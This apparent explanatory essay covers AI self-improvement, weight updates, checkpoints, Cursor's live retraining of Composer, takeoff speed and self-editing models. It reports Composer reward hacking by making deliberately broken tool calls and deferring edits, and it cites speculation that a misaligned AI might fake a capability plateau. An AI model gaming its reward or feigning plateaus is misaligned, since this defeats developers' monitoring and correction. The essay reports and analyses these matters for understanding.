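# Continuous or discrete AI self-improvement: weight changes, version numbers and takeoff

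## Weights, versions and the two pictures of self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to make better AI systems, which then give more help with the next round. People describe it in two ways. In one description, a machine designs a separate successor, which designs another, and so on. The other is based on current practice, in which developers repeatedly make small adjustments to an enormous set of numbers, and it is hard to say when one system ends and the next begins. People draw large conclusions from the choice between these descriptions, for example that a system that changes by small amounts must improve slowly, or that a new version can arrive with abilities nobody has prepared for.

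*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of the most explosive cases, defines self-improvement broadly. The definition covers every stage from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it. It includes an AI that improves its own files as well as one that builds an entirely new system, and it includes gains that soon fizzle out. By this definition, self-improvement has already partly begun. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that, according to the AI company Anthropic, its developers use AI to write more than 80 percent of their program code. The developers must still check that code line by line, and people still decide which part of it the AI should improve.

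### A coding model and its parts

Composer, a model that writes and edits software, is a useful example because its maker, Cursor, has described both the named releases and the small changes between them. Like other large language models, Composer is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that turns input text into output text. The *weights* are the numbers in that chain that training adjusts. Changing them changes how the model behaves, even if the arithmetic stays the same.

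In one *training step*, a program runs the model on a batch of data, works out which small change to each weight would have improved the result, and moves all the weights slightly in that direction. A training run consists of many such steps. From time to time the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a *checkpoint*. The arithmetic is no different at the step where the copy is saved, and the developer could have saved it a step earlier or later.

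According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a model with roughly a trillion weights that another company, Moonshot, had published for anyone to use. Training an already trained model further is called *fine-tuning*, and it usually takes far less computation than the original training.

A language model only produces text, so ordinary code around it has to open files and run tests. This code, called the *scaffold* or harness, passes on the user's request, carries out the commands the model writes, feeds back the results and controls when the model tries again. The scaffold can matter a good deal. Schmid's *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an AI agent that spent 17 hours and about $50 of computation working on the scaffold of another model, Kimi K3. The agent ran a set of tasks, inspected the failures, changed one part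 of the scaffold and tested again. Kimi K3 went from solving 69 of 89 tasks to 79, with no change to its weights.

A *release* is a checkpoint, with its surrounding software, that a developer offers to users under a name. Composer 2.5 is a release. Cursor also changes the checkpoint between named releases, so one name can cover several checkpoints. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle, which uses reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that such models read and write, from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. It turns the users' reactions into reward signals, calculates how to adjust all the weights, and tests whether the resulting checkpoint is worse. If the tests go well, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint. The cycle takes about five hours, so users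 can encounter several checkpoints in a day. Each brings a modest change at most. Cursor reports that when it compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the model's edits stayed in the users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

### Machines that design their successors

The idea of AI building AI is much older than this machinery. Good (1959) proposed in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. Whether it led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on the aims people gave the machines. The version of the argument that most people now quote is in Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965.

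"Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. It argues that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. The result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

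Most of this is close to true by definition, but an explosion also requires the process to repeat, with a first system creating a second and the second a third. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that this repetition is only implicit in Good's wording. An explosion also requires that the gains do not shrink too quickly. For a machine slightly better than the best human engineers, the next improvement might be far harder than the last one. Good gave a reason to take a chain of ever better machines seriously, but his argument leaves out the generation time, which is the time one round takes, so it gives no reason to expect any particular speed.

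Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described a self-improvement loop that runs inside a single program and needs no second machine. The reference entry *Seed AI* credits him with that term and defines it as a general AI that improves itself by recursively rewriting its own source code (the instructions that programmers write) without human intervention. It might start with little intelligence and pass the human level after many iterations. In Yudkowsky's account, the program would at first do little more than an optimising compiler, a tool that makes code run faster without changing the underlying method. Human programmers would do most of the work until the AI understood enough of its own design to contribute. A seed AI still changes by distinct edits, and the idea may not carry over to neural networks, whose abilities lie mostly in weights that nobody wrote.

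Both ideas are still in use. An online forum discussion, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, separates an "easy" kind, in which one model trains another from scratch, as if GPT-5 trained GPT-6, from a "hard" kind, in which an AI changes its own design while keeping all its memories and goals. One commenter objected that the matter is more of a continuum, since an AI coding tool that writes most of its own next version is already part of the way there. Another questioned whether a new version of oneself differs from a successor at all. The division also leaves out updates like Composer's, made every five hours, because the hard kind excludes changes that only alter the values of the weights and the easy kind requires a new model.

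### A system adjusted a little at a time

Those updates belong to the second picture. From one Composer checkpoint to the next, the network's layout can stay the same while its weights change slightly, and nobody designs a new machine. If Cursor saved a copy after every training step, neighbouring copies would be nearly identical. The first and last might differ a great deal, but no pair in between would obviously mark the start of a new system. In this sense a learned system has no natural boundaries between versions, and the existing ones come from Cursor's process. Checkpoints are five hours apart because Cursor needs that long to gather reactions, compute the changes and run its tests. A quicker process would divide the same development into smaller steps.

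Very little of Composer's improvement is *self*-improvement. People built the loop, users supply the judgement, and the model contributes its own behaviour, which Cursor scores and trains on. But the picture does not depend on who makes the adjustments. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several routes by which AI might improve AI, some of which change an existing system while others lead to a new one. An AI could develop ways to fine-tune its own weights or modify its harness, which would change the existing system. It could improve the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of the next model, which would produce something easier to call a successor. It could also design better chips, or better ways of making them, which would not change any model directly. A company can pursue all of these together.

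### Four meanings of “continuous”

In March 2025, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, explained in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had once seen the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across cognitive tasks, as a discontinuous moment. It now saw the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, called this confusing in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* and asked what "continuous" meant. The question was reasonable, because people can use the word to answer at least four different questions.

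One question is whether the systems that could exist, built or not, form a continuum. Sets of weights nearly do. Averaging the weights of Monday's Composer and Friday's, pair by pair, gives a third set that the same program can run, although computers store numbers to limited precision, so the continuum is really a very fine grid. The averaged model may not behave like something in between, and the average of two good models may be a bad one. Code is different, since a text halfway between two versions of a scaffold will usually not run at all. The blogger niplav draws a similar contrast between the discrete, error-corrected computation at which computers excel and the continuous, error-resistant kind found in neural networks and brains.

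A separate question is whether changes arrive in steps or continuously. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that capability rises in steps, because every loop through which AI improves AI takes some time to complete. It compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker, where the sound has to travel round the loop before the volume can increase again. If the two are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second. Listeners often miss steps that short, so the howl seems to swell smoothly and a continuous model describes it well enough. Loops that involve a new AI model or a new chip may take months or years, which makes the steps harder to ignore.

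In a curve of measured capability, a true step jumps from one value to another with nothing between. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on disagreements about AI safety, distinguishes this from a slope so steep that it looks like a step from a distance. Measurements cannot always distinguish the two, because developers test a finite number of checkpoints and have to guess how capability changed between them. In practice, therefore, a discontinuity means a jump well above what the earlier trend predicted. Whether a rise counts as a discontinuity can also depend on the horizontal axis. In the essay's example, the rise of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, programs that play the board game Go, looks much less abrupt when plotted against the effort spent on learning instead of the calendar date.

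The fourth question is whether users and overseers meet the change gradually, which depends on the developer's decisions about release. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles smoothly every four months inside a company. If the company publishes a model every two months, each release is about 1.4 times as capable as the last on that measure. If it publishes once a year, each is eight times as capable. The jump is 2^(*m*/*d*), where *m* is the time between releases and *d* is the doubling time. With yearly releases, the public sees a sudden jump where the company's engineers see smooth growth, although the underlying development is the same on both schedules.

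Discrete changes can also produce gradual improvement. The edits to Kimi K3's scaffold, for example, were separate changes to its code. If a developer made many such edits, and each let the system complete one more task in the test set, capability would rise in small, fairly even steps. The developer could also release the new scaffold gradually, to a few users at first and to everyone over several weeks.

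### Why a smooth rise can still be a fast one

*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Its speed is how long the passage takes, and its shape is whether it includes jumps. Writers often fail to distinguish the two. According to a textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, people use "fast takeoff", "hard takeoff" and "FOOM" interchangeably. Yet the textbook also illustrates a "fast continuous takeoff", in which the growth rate keeps rising but the curve has no jumps. Smooth growth can be fast even at a constant rate. A quantity that doubles every week is 1,024 times as large after ten weeks. A takeoff can also be discontinuous but slow overall, for example if capability rose in one day by as much as it had in the previous five years and then stayed flat for a decade. The researcher Paul Christiano expects slightly worse versions of a transformative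 system to come first. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* contrasts this view with Yudkowsky's.

A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* imagined an AI that goes from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours, and saw no practical difference between that and a true jump. The essay's author replied that intermediate systems would still exist and that developers with fast enough oversight could choose to stop training at one of them. Another commenter doubted that developers would know when to stop, since a misaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with theirs) might fake a plateau. The author's reply holds only if people can learn from an intermediate system and act before capability grows much further. If capability doubles every week and overseers need two weeks to run their tests and act on them, it will have grown fourfold before they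 can intervene. If it doubles every day, it will have grown by a factor of more than 16,000 in the same two weeks.

Forecasters who expect a smooth rise can extend a trend line, even a steep one, and correct it as new models appear, while those who expect a jump have to doubt that earlier data will apply after it. Oversight also depends on whether improvement is gradual. *Continuity Assumptions* proposes that developers keep testing a model for deception while they train it, because if ability grows continuously, clumsy deception should appear before competent deception. In a small and harmless precedent, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because its reward never penalised it for code it had not written. Its rate of editing began to fall, and Jackson and colleagues write that it would have dropped steeply if they had let it continue. They noticed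 the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. If a fault had appeared at full strength between two checks, it would have reached users before the developers could catch it.

OpenAI believed that AI progress is continuous, and concluded that developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one in use. If progress were discontinuous, it reasoned, they would have to treat present systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant, as the company did when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. But learning from use assumes that releases are frequent and similar enough for people to learn between them, which smooth progress inside a laboratory does not ensure. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists larger jumps per release among the dangers of recursive self-improvement, because society would lose the chance to learn from the harms of moderately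 powerful AI. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected for a different reason, arguing that the company's new account inclines it towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

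## How training updates become checkpoints and releases

A release begins as a long series of small calculations, one for each training step. In its simplest form the calculation is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t))

Here w(t) is all the weights after t steps. L is the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network does on the current batch of data. ∇L is the *gradient*, which lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Because of the minus sign, each weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss. The *learning rate*, η, is a small number that controls how far the weights move. Most developers use a refinement called Adam, which sets each weight's step size from its recent gradients, but Adam also proceeds one step at a time.

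### One update by hand

Suppose a network has a single weight, w = 0.02, and multiplies its input by that weight. For an input of 1, the correct output is 0.025. The loss is the squared error, L = (w − 0.025)², which starts at 0.000025. The gradient is 2(w − 0.025) = −0.01, so a larger weight would lower the loss. With a learning rate of 0.001, the new weight is 0.02 − 0.001 × (−0.01) = 0.02001, and the loss falls by about 0.4 percent. For a model like Composer, the trainer does this for roughly a trillion weights at once. It uses a new batch at every step, so successive gradients point in somewhat different directions.

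Gradient flow is a version of training without steps, in which the weights change continuously, following dw/dt = −∇L(w). When the steps are small, ordinary training gives nearly the same result. In the example, each step multiplies the remaining error by 0.998, so 13.51 percent of it is left after 1,000 steps, while gradient flow would leave 13.53 percent. With a learning rate of 1.1, however, each step multiplies the error by −1.2, so the weight overshoots its target in alternating directions, by more each time, and never settles, whereas gradient flow still would. Training therefore approximates a smooth path only while its steps are small enough.

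### Gaps between stored numbers

A weight cannot take every value either, because a computer stores it in a fixed number of bits. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, the values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. The closest to 0.02 is 0.0200195, and the next one up is 0.0201416. If the trainer adds the update of 0.00001 to 0.0200195 and rounds to the nearest value, the weight doesn't change, even if the trainer repeats this a thousand times.

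Developers commonly avoid the problem by keeping a finer copy of the weights, often in 32 bits, where the gap near 0.02 is about two billionths. The trainer adds each update to the finer copy, then rounds the result to get the 16-bit weight that the network runs on. If a weight starts at 0.0200195 and each update adds 0.00001, the finer copy changes at every step, but the 16-bit weight stays the same for six steps. The seventh update brings the total change to more than half the 16-bit gap, so the 16-bit weight jumps to its next value.

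Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Just above 1, bfloat16 values are about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.003 to 1 twice, rounding each time, gives 1, but adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and 1 plus 0.006 rounds up to 1.0078. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for training Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that such differences rarely matter when people use a finished model. He says they can ruin reinforcement learning, where the training signal is weak.

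Composer 2's base model is especially sensitive to small numerical differences because it is a *mixture of experts*. For each token, a layer scores its blocks, called experts, and runs only the top few, for example eight out of 384. A difference in the fifth decimal place can change which expert is the last one selected. The trainer may then adjust an expert that had no part in producing the answer. One remedy is to record which experts ran and pass that list to the trainer.

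### From a training run to a candidate for release

The update rule keeps the same form throughout development, while the data and the loss change from stage to stage. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues on a narrower selection of text. For Composer 2, this included a further round of prediction on code at almost the scale of pretraining, according to Federico Cassano, who leads research on the model at Cursor. In reinforcement learning, which came next, the developer has the model attempt whole tasks, scores the outcomes, and changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A single attempt may involve 50 rounds of writing and tool use, and the trainer may compare 16 or even 128 attempts at the same task.

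In this last stage, each training step took five to fifteen minutes and produced a new set of weights about a terabyte in size, which amounts to 96 to 288 sets a day. Cursor spread the work over four clusters around the world, so it had to send the new weights long distances. Dzhulgakov told Sequoia Capital that many weights do not change at each step, and that the difference between consecutive sets might be 20 times smaller than the full model. He attributes this to the precise adjustments that reinforcement learning makes. Rounding may also contribute, since an update smaller than half the gap between adjacent storable values can leave the stored weight unchanged.

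While the trainer computes new weights, the other machines continue to attempt tasks with the latest set they have received, so the trainer often trains on attempts by a version a few steps old. Several nearly identical versions can therefore be in use at once within a single training run.

The developer saves some of these versions as checkpoints and compares them on tests it has kept out of the training data. It may choose an earlier checkpoint if a later one does worse. It may also store the weights at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run, in which case users receive slightly different weights from any that training produced. A checkpoint becomes the release when the developer decides to stop training, test it and publish it. Most developers then leave the weights unchanged until the next release.

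### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, by contrast, keeps updating Composer in its five-hour cycle. Before each deployment, it runs tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for things the new checkpoint does significantly worse than the previous one. Jackson and colleagues explain that a short cycle lets them train on feedback about the version they are changing, or very nearly the same one. Training on feedback about older versions would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even fresh feedback is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of it.

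In the live comparison of Composer 1.5 versions, the largest reported gain was a 10.3 percent drop in waiting time. Jackson and colleagues do not report the number of users, the margin of error or the number of checkpoints between the versions, so the gain per cycle is unknown. If 20 cycles had produced the 2.28 percent rise in edits that users kept, each would have contributed about 0.1 percent, which no individual user would notice.

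Training on users' reactions can also lead to *reward hacking*, in which the model scores better without serving the developer's purpose. Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to make deliberately broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those failures didn't lower its score. Cursor responded by treating broken calls as negative examples. Composer's habit of asking questions to put off risky edits also arose because nothing in the reward reversed the incentive as edits became rarer.

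Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users want working code and each attempted hack is in effect a bug report. This is partly right, but in both cases users' displeasure wasn't enough to correct the fault, and Cursor's staff had to change the training system.

Live training has other limits. Cassano points out that it cannot create a model from scratch, since people will not use a bad model long enough to supply feedback. The model also gets only one attempt at each user's task, whereas it can attempt a simulated task many times for comparison, and expensive processors stand idle while Cursor waits for users to react. Most training is therefore still simulated. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2.

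The interval between live updates may grow. Composer now receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but an agent that works in the background for several hours will receive it much later. Cassano expects Cursor will have to lengthen the cycle again as tasks get longer. If so, more capable agents could be updated less often from live use, although each piece of feedback would cover a complete piece of work.

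### Why new learning can erase old learning

Cursor repeatedly trains Composer on one kind of work. *Continual learning* is more ambitious because a model would keep adding new knowledge and skills while in use, without losing what it had learned. Ordinary chatbots do not do this. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a model it did well in a conversation does not change its weights, because developers change them in large chunks before deployment.

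The main obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of old abilities when training on new material overwrites the weights that supported them. Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and that task A needs w = 1 while task B needs w = 3. Training on A moves the weight to 1, and training on B then moves it to 3, so the network can no longer do A. The update does nothing to preserve A because the loss measures only the current data. A large network has far more weights, but its tasks still share many of them.

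IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* groups the remedies into three families. Replay mixes earlier data into the new training. Dynamic architectures give the network extra capacity for new skills. Regularisation limits how far important weights may move. A well-known example of regularisation is elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. In the one-weight network, it adds a penalty, so training on B minimises (w − 3)² + c(w − 1)². With c = 1 the weight settles at 2, and with c = 3 it settles at 1.5. A larger c preserves more of A but lets the network learn less of B. The method works better in a large network because it can put a low penalty on weights that A hardly uses and let training on B change those.

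Researchers disagree about how much of an obstacle the lack of continual learning is. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was some evidence that the problem is less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

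Google Research published one candidate method in October 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the method alternates between two phases. While "awake", the model stores new information in fast, temporary components. While "asleep", it accepts no input, moves the information into previously unused parameters and then trains on examples it generated. In a test where the model learned several unfamiliar languages one after another, it forgot almost nothing of the earlier ones, while ordinary fine-tuning led to forgetting. Google has presented the method as research and has not announced it as part of a product. The method would keep updates discrete, since learning reaches the long-term weights only during the sleep phase.

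### Models that write their own updates

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which the model writes its own training material, whereas people decide what the model trains on in the methods above. The model writes *self-edits*, which are texts containing training examples or settings such as the learning rate. In an inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes down several implications of it, and ordinary fine-tuning then trains the model on them. The updated model has to answer questions about the passage without seeing it. In an outer loop, the researchers train the model to write more self-edits like the ones that led to good answers. Gradient descent still makes every change to the weights.

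A model with seven billion weights answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly before any training on the passages. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5 percent, and adding implications the model had written itself raised it to 39.7 percent. After two rounds of the outer loop it reached 47.0 percent, slightly above the 46.3 percent achieved with material written by the much larger GPT-4.1. In a second experiment, on visual puzzles, a smaller model chose from a menu of ways to vary the examples and configure its own training. The share of self-edits that led to a correct answer rose from 20 to 72.5 percent. This result covers only eight test puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

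SEAL is also slow. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, so a round of 50 passages with five self-edits each would take two to three hours if the tests ran sequentially. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits for one passage after another, the model's performance on earlier passages gradually declined. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes the system, including its scaffold. Both projects, however, restrict self-edits to training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies.

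A more direct approach is to edit the weights without training. In November 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had edited the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. Later that month, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) described a model with 27 billion weights that was given access to them. The model could write code to read and replace its weights, and run itself up to 20 times to test the result. The software blocked it from using gradients or optimisers.

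The model's main fault was that many of its answers to mathematics problems ran on until they hit a length limit. In one session, it compared its internal signals on finished and unfinished answers, found a direction in which they differed, and wrote an edit that slightly weakened this direction in one early layer. The edit replaced a weight matrix W with W − 0.05uuᵀW, where u is the direction. Accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2 to 58.3 percent. In eight later sessions, the researchers' software tested each proposed edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model submitted an edit in three sessions and withdrew in the other five. The best edit added 0.5 to a bias term in many layers. It raised accuracy by 6.6 points on 490 problems that no session had used, and fewer answers hit the length limit.

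Fan and colleagues plot these sessions as a rising line, but every session started again from the original weights. The eight sessions are therefore better understood as separate attempts than as a loop in which each improvement helps with the next. Ability also mattered, since models of four and nine billion weights from the same family broke themselves by adding random noise to their own weights. Fan and colleagues call self-rewriting "a necessary step toward recursive self-improvement", but the experiment gives little evidence that it is necessary. A model can also help improve itself by writing better training material for itself, as in SEAL, which uses ordinary gradients.

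Other researchers doubt that direct editing is a new kind of learning. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026), a post from a group at the University of California, San Diego, argues that Astra's edit is a form of activation steering, an existing technique that pushes a network's internal signals in a fixed direction. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports that plain gradient descent can find a useful edit to a small model in minutes, and that this edit stops repetitive loops without adding skill. But Astra's edit produced better reasoning when the small model had room for very long answers, and combining the two edits worked better than either alone.

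### Memory with fixed weights

A model can also use new information from its prompt without any change to its weights. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) demonstrates this with six tasks, such as giving a word's antonym or adding seven to a number. On average, a model got 0.3 percent of the answers right with no examples and 89.3 percent with 16 examples in the prompt and the same weights. Four frontier models also wrote edits to put these abilities into the weights, and the averages with those edits were between 88.5 and 93.0 percent. The same ability can therefore come from the prompt or from the weights. An edit affects every later conversation with that copy of the model, while the examples have to be in the prompt each time.

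Memory features typically extend the first approach. Ordinary software saves notes from one conversation and adds the relevant ones to a later prompt. Composer does something similar within a long task. It can hold about 200,000 tokens at once, and as it runs out of room, it summarises its work and continues from the summary. It learned to summarise well through reinforcement learning, but its weights need not change while it works. In October 2026 Meta introduced Active Memory with its Muse Wonder models. Mobile Computing Today's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as a way to keep information across conversations and retrieve it when needed. Saved text would be enough for this.

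Fixed weights still seem to be the norm for deployed frontier models in late 2026. Fan and colleagues wrote in November that a language model "is trained once and frozen". The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* reports that in March Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik complained that deployed systems stop learning and depend on engineers to retrain them. Cursor's real-time training is an exception, though it updates one set of weights for all its users rather than learning separately from each. Other companies could be doing something similar without announcing it.

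Developers also have a practical reason to keep weights fixed. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says that people trust a model partly because what worked yesterday should work today, and that a continuously learning model could start to behave differently for different users. If each user had separate weights, tests of one shared checkpoint would no longer cover them all. Memory files can also make a model's behavior vary between users, but a person can read, correct or delete them. To undo a weight update, the developer usually has to return to an earlier checkpoint, which also removes everything the model has learned since.

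## How much a small change in weights can do

A single training step usually changes a model's behaviour very little. To see why, let f(w) be something measurable about a model with weights w, such as the score it gives to one possible next word. If δ is the list of small changes to the weights, then

f(w + δ) ≈ f(w) + ∇f(w)·δ

The gradient here lists the slopes of f rather than of the loss. The dot means multiplying each slope by the change in that weight and adding up the products. This is the *first-order approximation*, in which half the change has half the effect.

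The total change in the score depends on whether the weight changes all push it the same way. Suppose a billion weights each have a slope of 0.001, positive or negative, and each weight moves by 0.00001. If the moves are random, their effects mostly cancel and the score changes by about 0.0003. If every weight moves in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 10, which multiplies the odds of that word by about 22,000. Rounding errors resemble the random case, so rounding billions of weights at once usually does little harm. Training is closer to the coordinated case, because it uses the gradient to choose which way to move each weight.

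The approximation ignores curvature, the change in the slopes as the weights move. The missing term is ½δᵀHδ, where H lists how fast each slope changes. This term is tiny when δ is, but it can dominate when someone sets an important weight to zero. The approximation also describes the model's scores, which vary smoothly, but its text can change abruptly. If a model always picks the likeliest word and the top two candidates have probabilities of 50.1 and 49.9 percent, a tiny change in the weights can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

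A change in weights can even leave a model's current behaviour almost the same but alter how it responds to its next round of training. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes a case in which training on documents links two behaviours. The link appears only later, when fine-tuning on one behaviour brings out the other. In terms of the formula, the document training hardly changes f(w) but does change ∇f(w).

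People also mean different things by a small change. It can mean changing few weights, changing each weight slightly, or using little computation, and none of these implies the others. Setting one weight to zero changes a single number, but possibly by a lot. Fine-tuning for twenty minutes on one processor uses little computation, but it may change nearly every weight in the model.

### Removing a single weight

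*Cherry on Top* (Cui and Wang, 2024) found that a small subset of a language model's weights has a disproportionate influence on its performance, while the vast majority have little effect. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that other researchers have found they can remove 30 to 50 percent of a model's weights without retraining it.

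The most extreme exception is in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which reports that removing a single weight can destroy a model's ability to write text. Perplexity, which is roughly how many words the model is choosing between, rose about a thousandfold, and accuracy on standard tests fell to the level of guessing. Apple's summary of the work gives the example of Llama-7B, which has about seven billion weights, one of them indispensable. Removing thousands of other unusual weights, including some larger ones, did only slight damage.

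The critical weight is in an early layer, where it produces one extremely large internal signal. Connections that bypass the later layers carry this signal through the rest of the network. Overall, the signal lowers the probability of very common words such as "the", so those words dominate the output when the weight is removed.

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the experiment on five models, using the published locations of these weights. Some models have several. All five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, perplexity rose by a factor of 3,663, and accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from 61 to 27 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. In the larger OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on the same questions fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent, probably because ranking four given answers is easier than composing text. Five other models showed no measurable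 effect, but for those the researchers removed the largest weights, so they may have missed the critical ones. Their claim that the effect is not universal therefore needs a better test.

They also tried to improve the two OLMo models by training only their largest weights, between 100 and 8,192 of them. Accuracy fell to the level of random guessing every time. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers instead raised accuracy to 64 percent, above the smaller model's starting point. Changing one weight can ruin a model, but the weights that can do the most damage are poor places to make improvements. Improving a model seems to require changing many weights together.

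Mixture-of-experts models have a similar imbalance on a larger scale. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are pivotal to these models.

### How much reinforcement learning alters

Reinforcement learning can normally change every weight in a model. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after such training and found that 68.5 to 96 percent of the weights had not changed. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, the figure was 86 percent after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, left only 6 to 15 percent of the weights unchanged.

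The 14 percent of weights that changed in DeepSeek-R1-Zero comes to about 94 billion out of 671 billion, and the changes were spread fairly evenly through almost every layer. A weight counted as unchanged if its stored 16-bit value differed by no more than 0.00001, so some of the "unchanged" weights may have moved by amounts too small to count.

To test whether the unchanged weights mattered to the training, the researchers went back to the original model and repeated the training with those weights frozen. On a set of mathematics problems, the second model scored 72.2 percent and the first 69.8 percent. No weight differed by more than 0.0001 between the two. The method has limited practical use because the researchers had to complete the first run to learn which weights to train in the second. But the result does suggest that the original model largely determines which weights change. Two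 runs with different random seeds changed sets of weights that overlapped by about 60 percent, compared with the 37 percent expected by chance.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to the training data. In reinforcement learning, a model usually learns from its own attempts, or from text very like them, so the update only has to make some existing behaviors more frequent. Imitating someone else's answers may also require the model to change its vocabulary, layout and order of steps.

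### Training with thirteen numbers

Developers can also restrict an update deliberately. The most common method is *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a correction to them:

W′ = W + γBA

W is one of the network's weight matrices, γ is a constant, and A and B are two much smaller matrices that training adjusts. The *rank* is the number of rows in A, which is also the number of columns in B. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights, but a rank-1 correction needs only 8,000 trained numbers. The product of B and A can still change all 16 million weights, though every row of the change must be a multiple of the same row.

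*LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, compared these adapters with training all the weights. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, rank-1 adapters did as well as full training. The study attributes this to how little information the rewards supply. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. If the reward for each attempt conveys one bit, right or wrong, the run supplies about 320,000 bits, and the rank-1 adapter had three million trained numbers, more than enough to store them. Imitating a long written answer supplies far more information, and small adapters fall behind full training when a supervised dataset is very large. They also do worse when attached only to the network's attention layers.

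Adapters save memory as well. *Tina* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with rank-32 adapters on a model of 1.5 billion weights, using two graphics processors.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) takes this much further. Its method, TinyLoRA, builds fixed patterns of change for each weight matrix from the directions in which the matrix already acts most strongly. Training adjusts only the strength of these patterns, and many matrices can share the same setting. With just 13 trained numbers (26 bytes), a Qwen2.5 model of about seven billion weights reached 91 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems.

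How large a gain that was is unclear. Morris and colleagues give the starting score as 76 percent in their discussion, but their detailed results list 88.2 percent for this model and 76.0 percent for a smaller one. If 88.2 is right, the gain on GSM8K was less than four points. Their broader results are more persuasive:

| Numbers trained | Average score on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3% |
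| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% |

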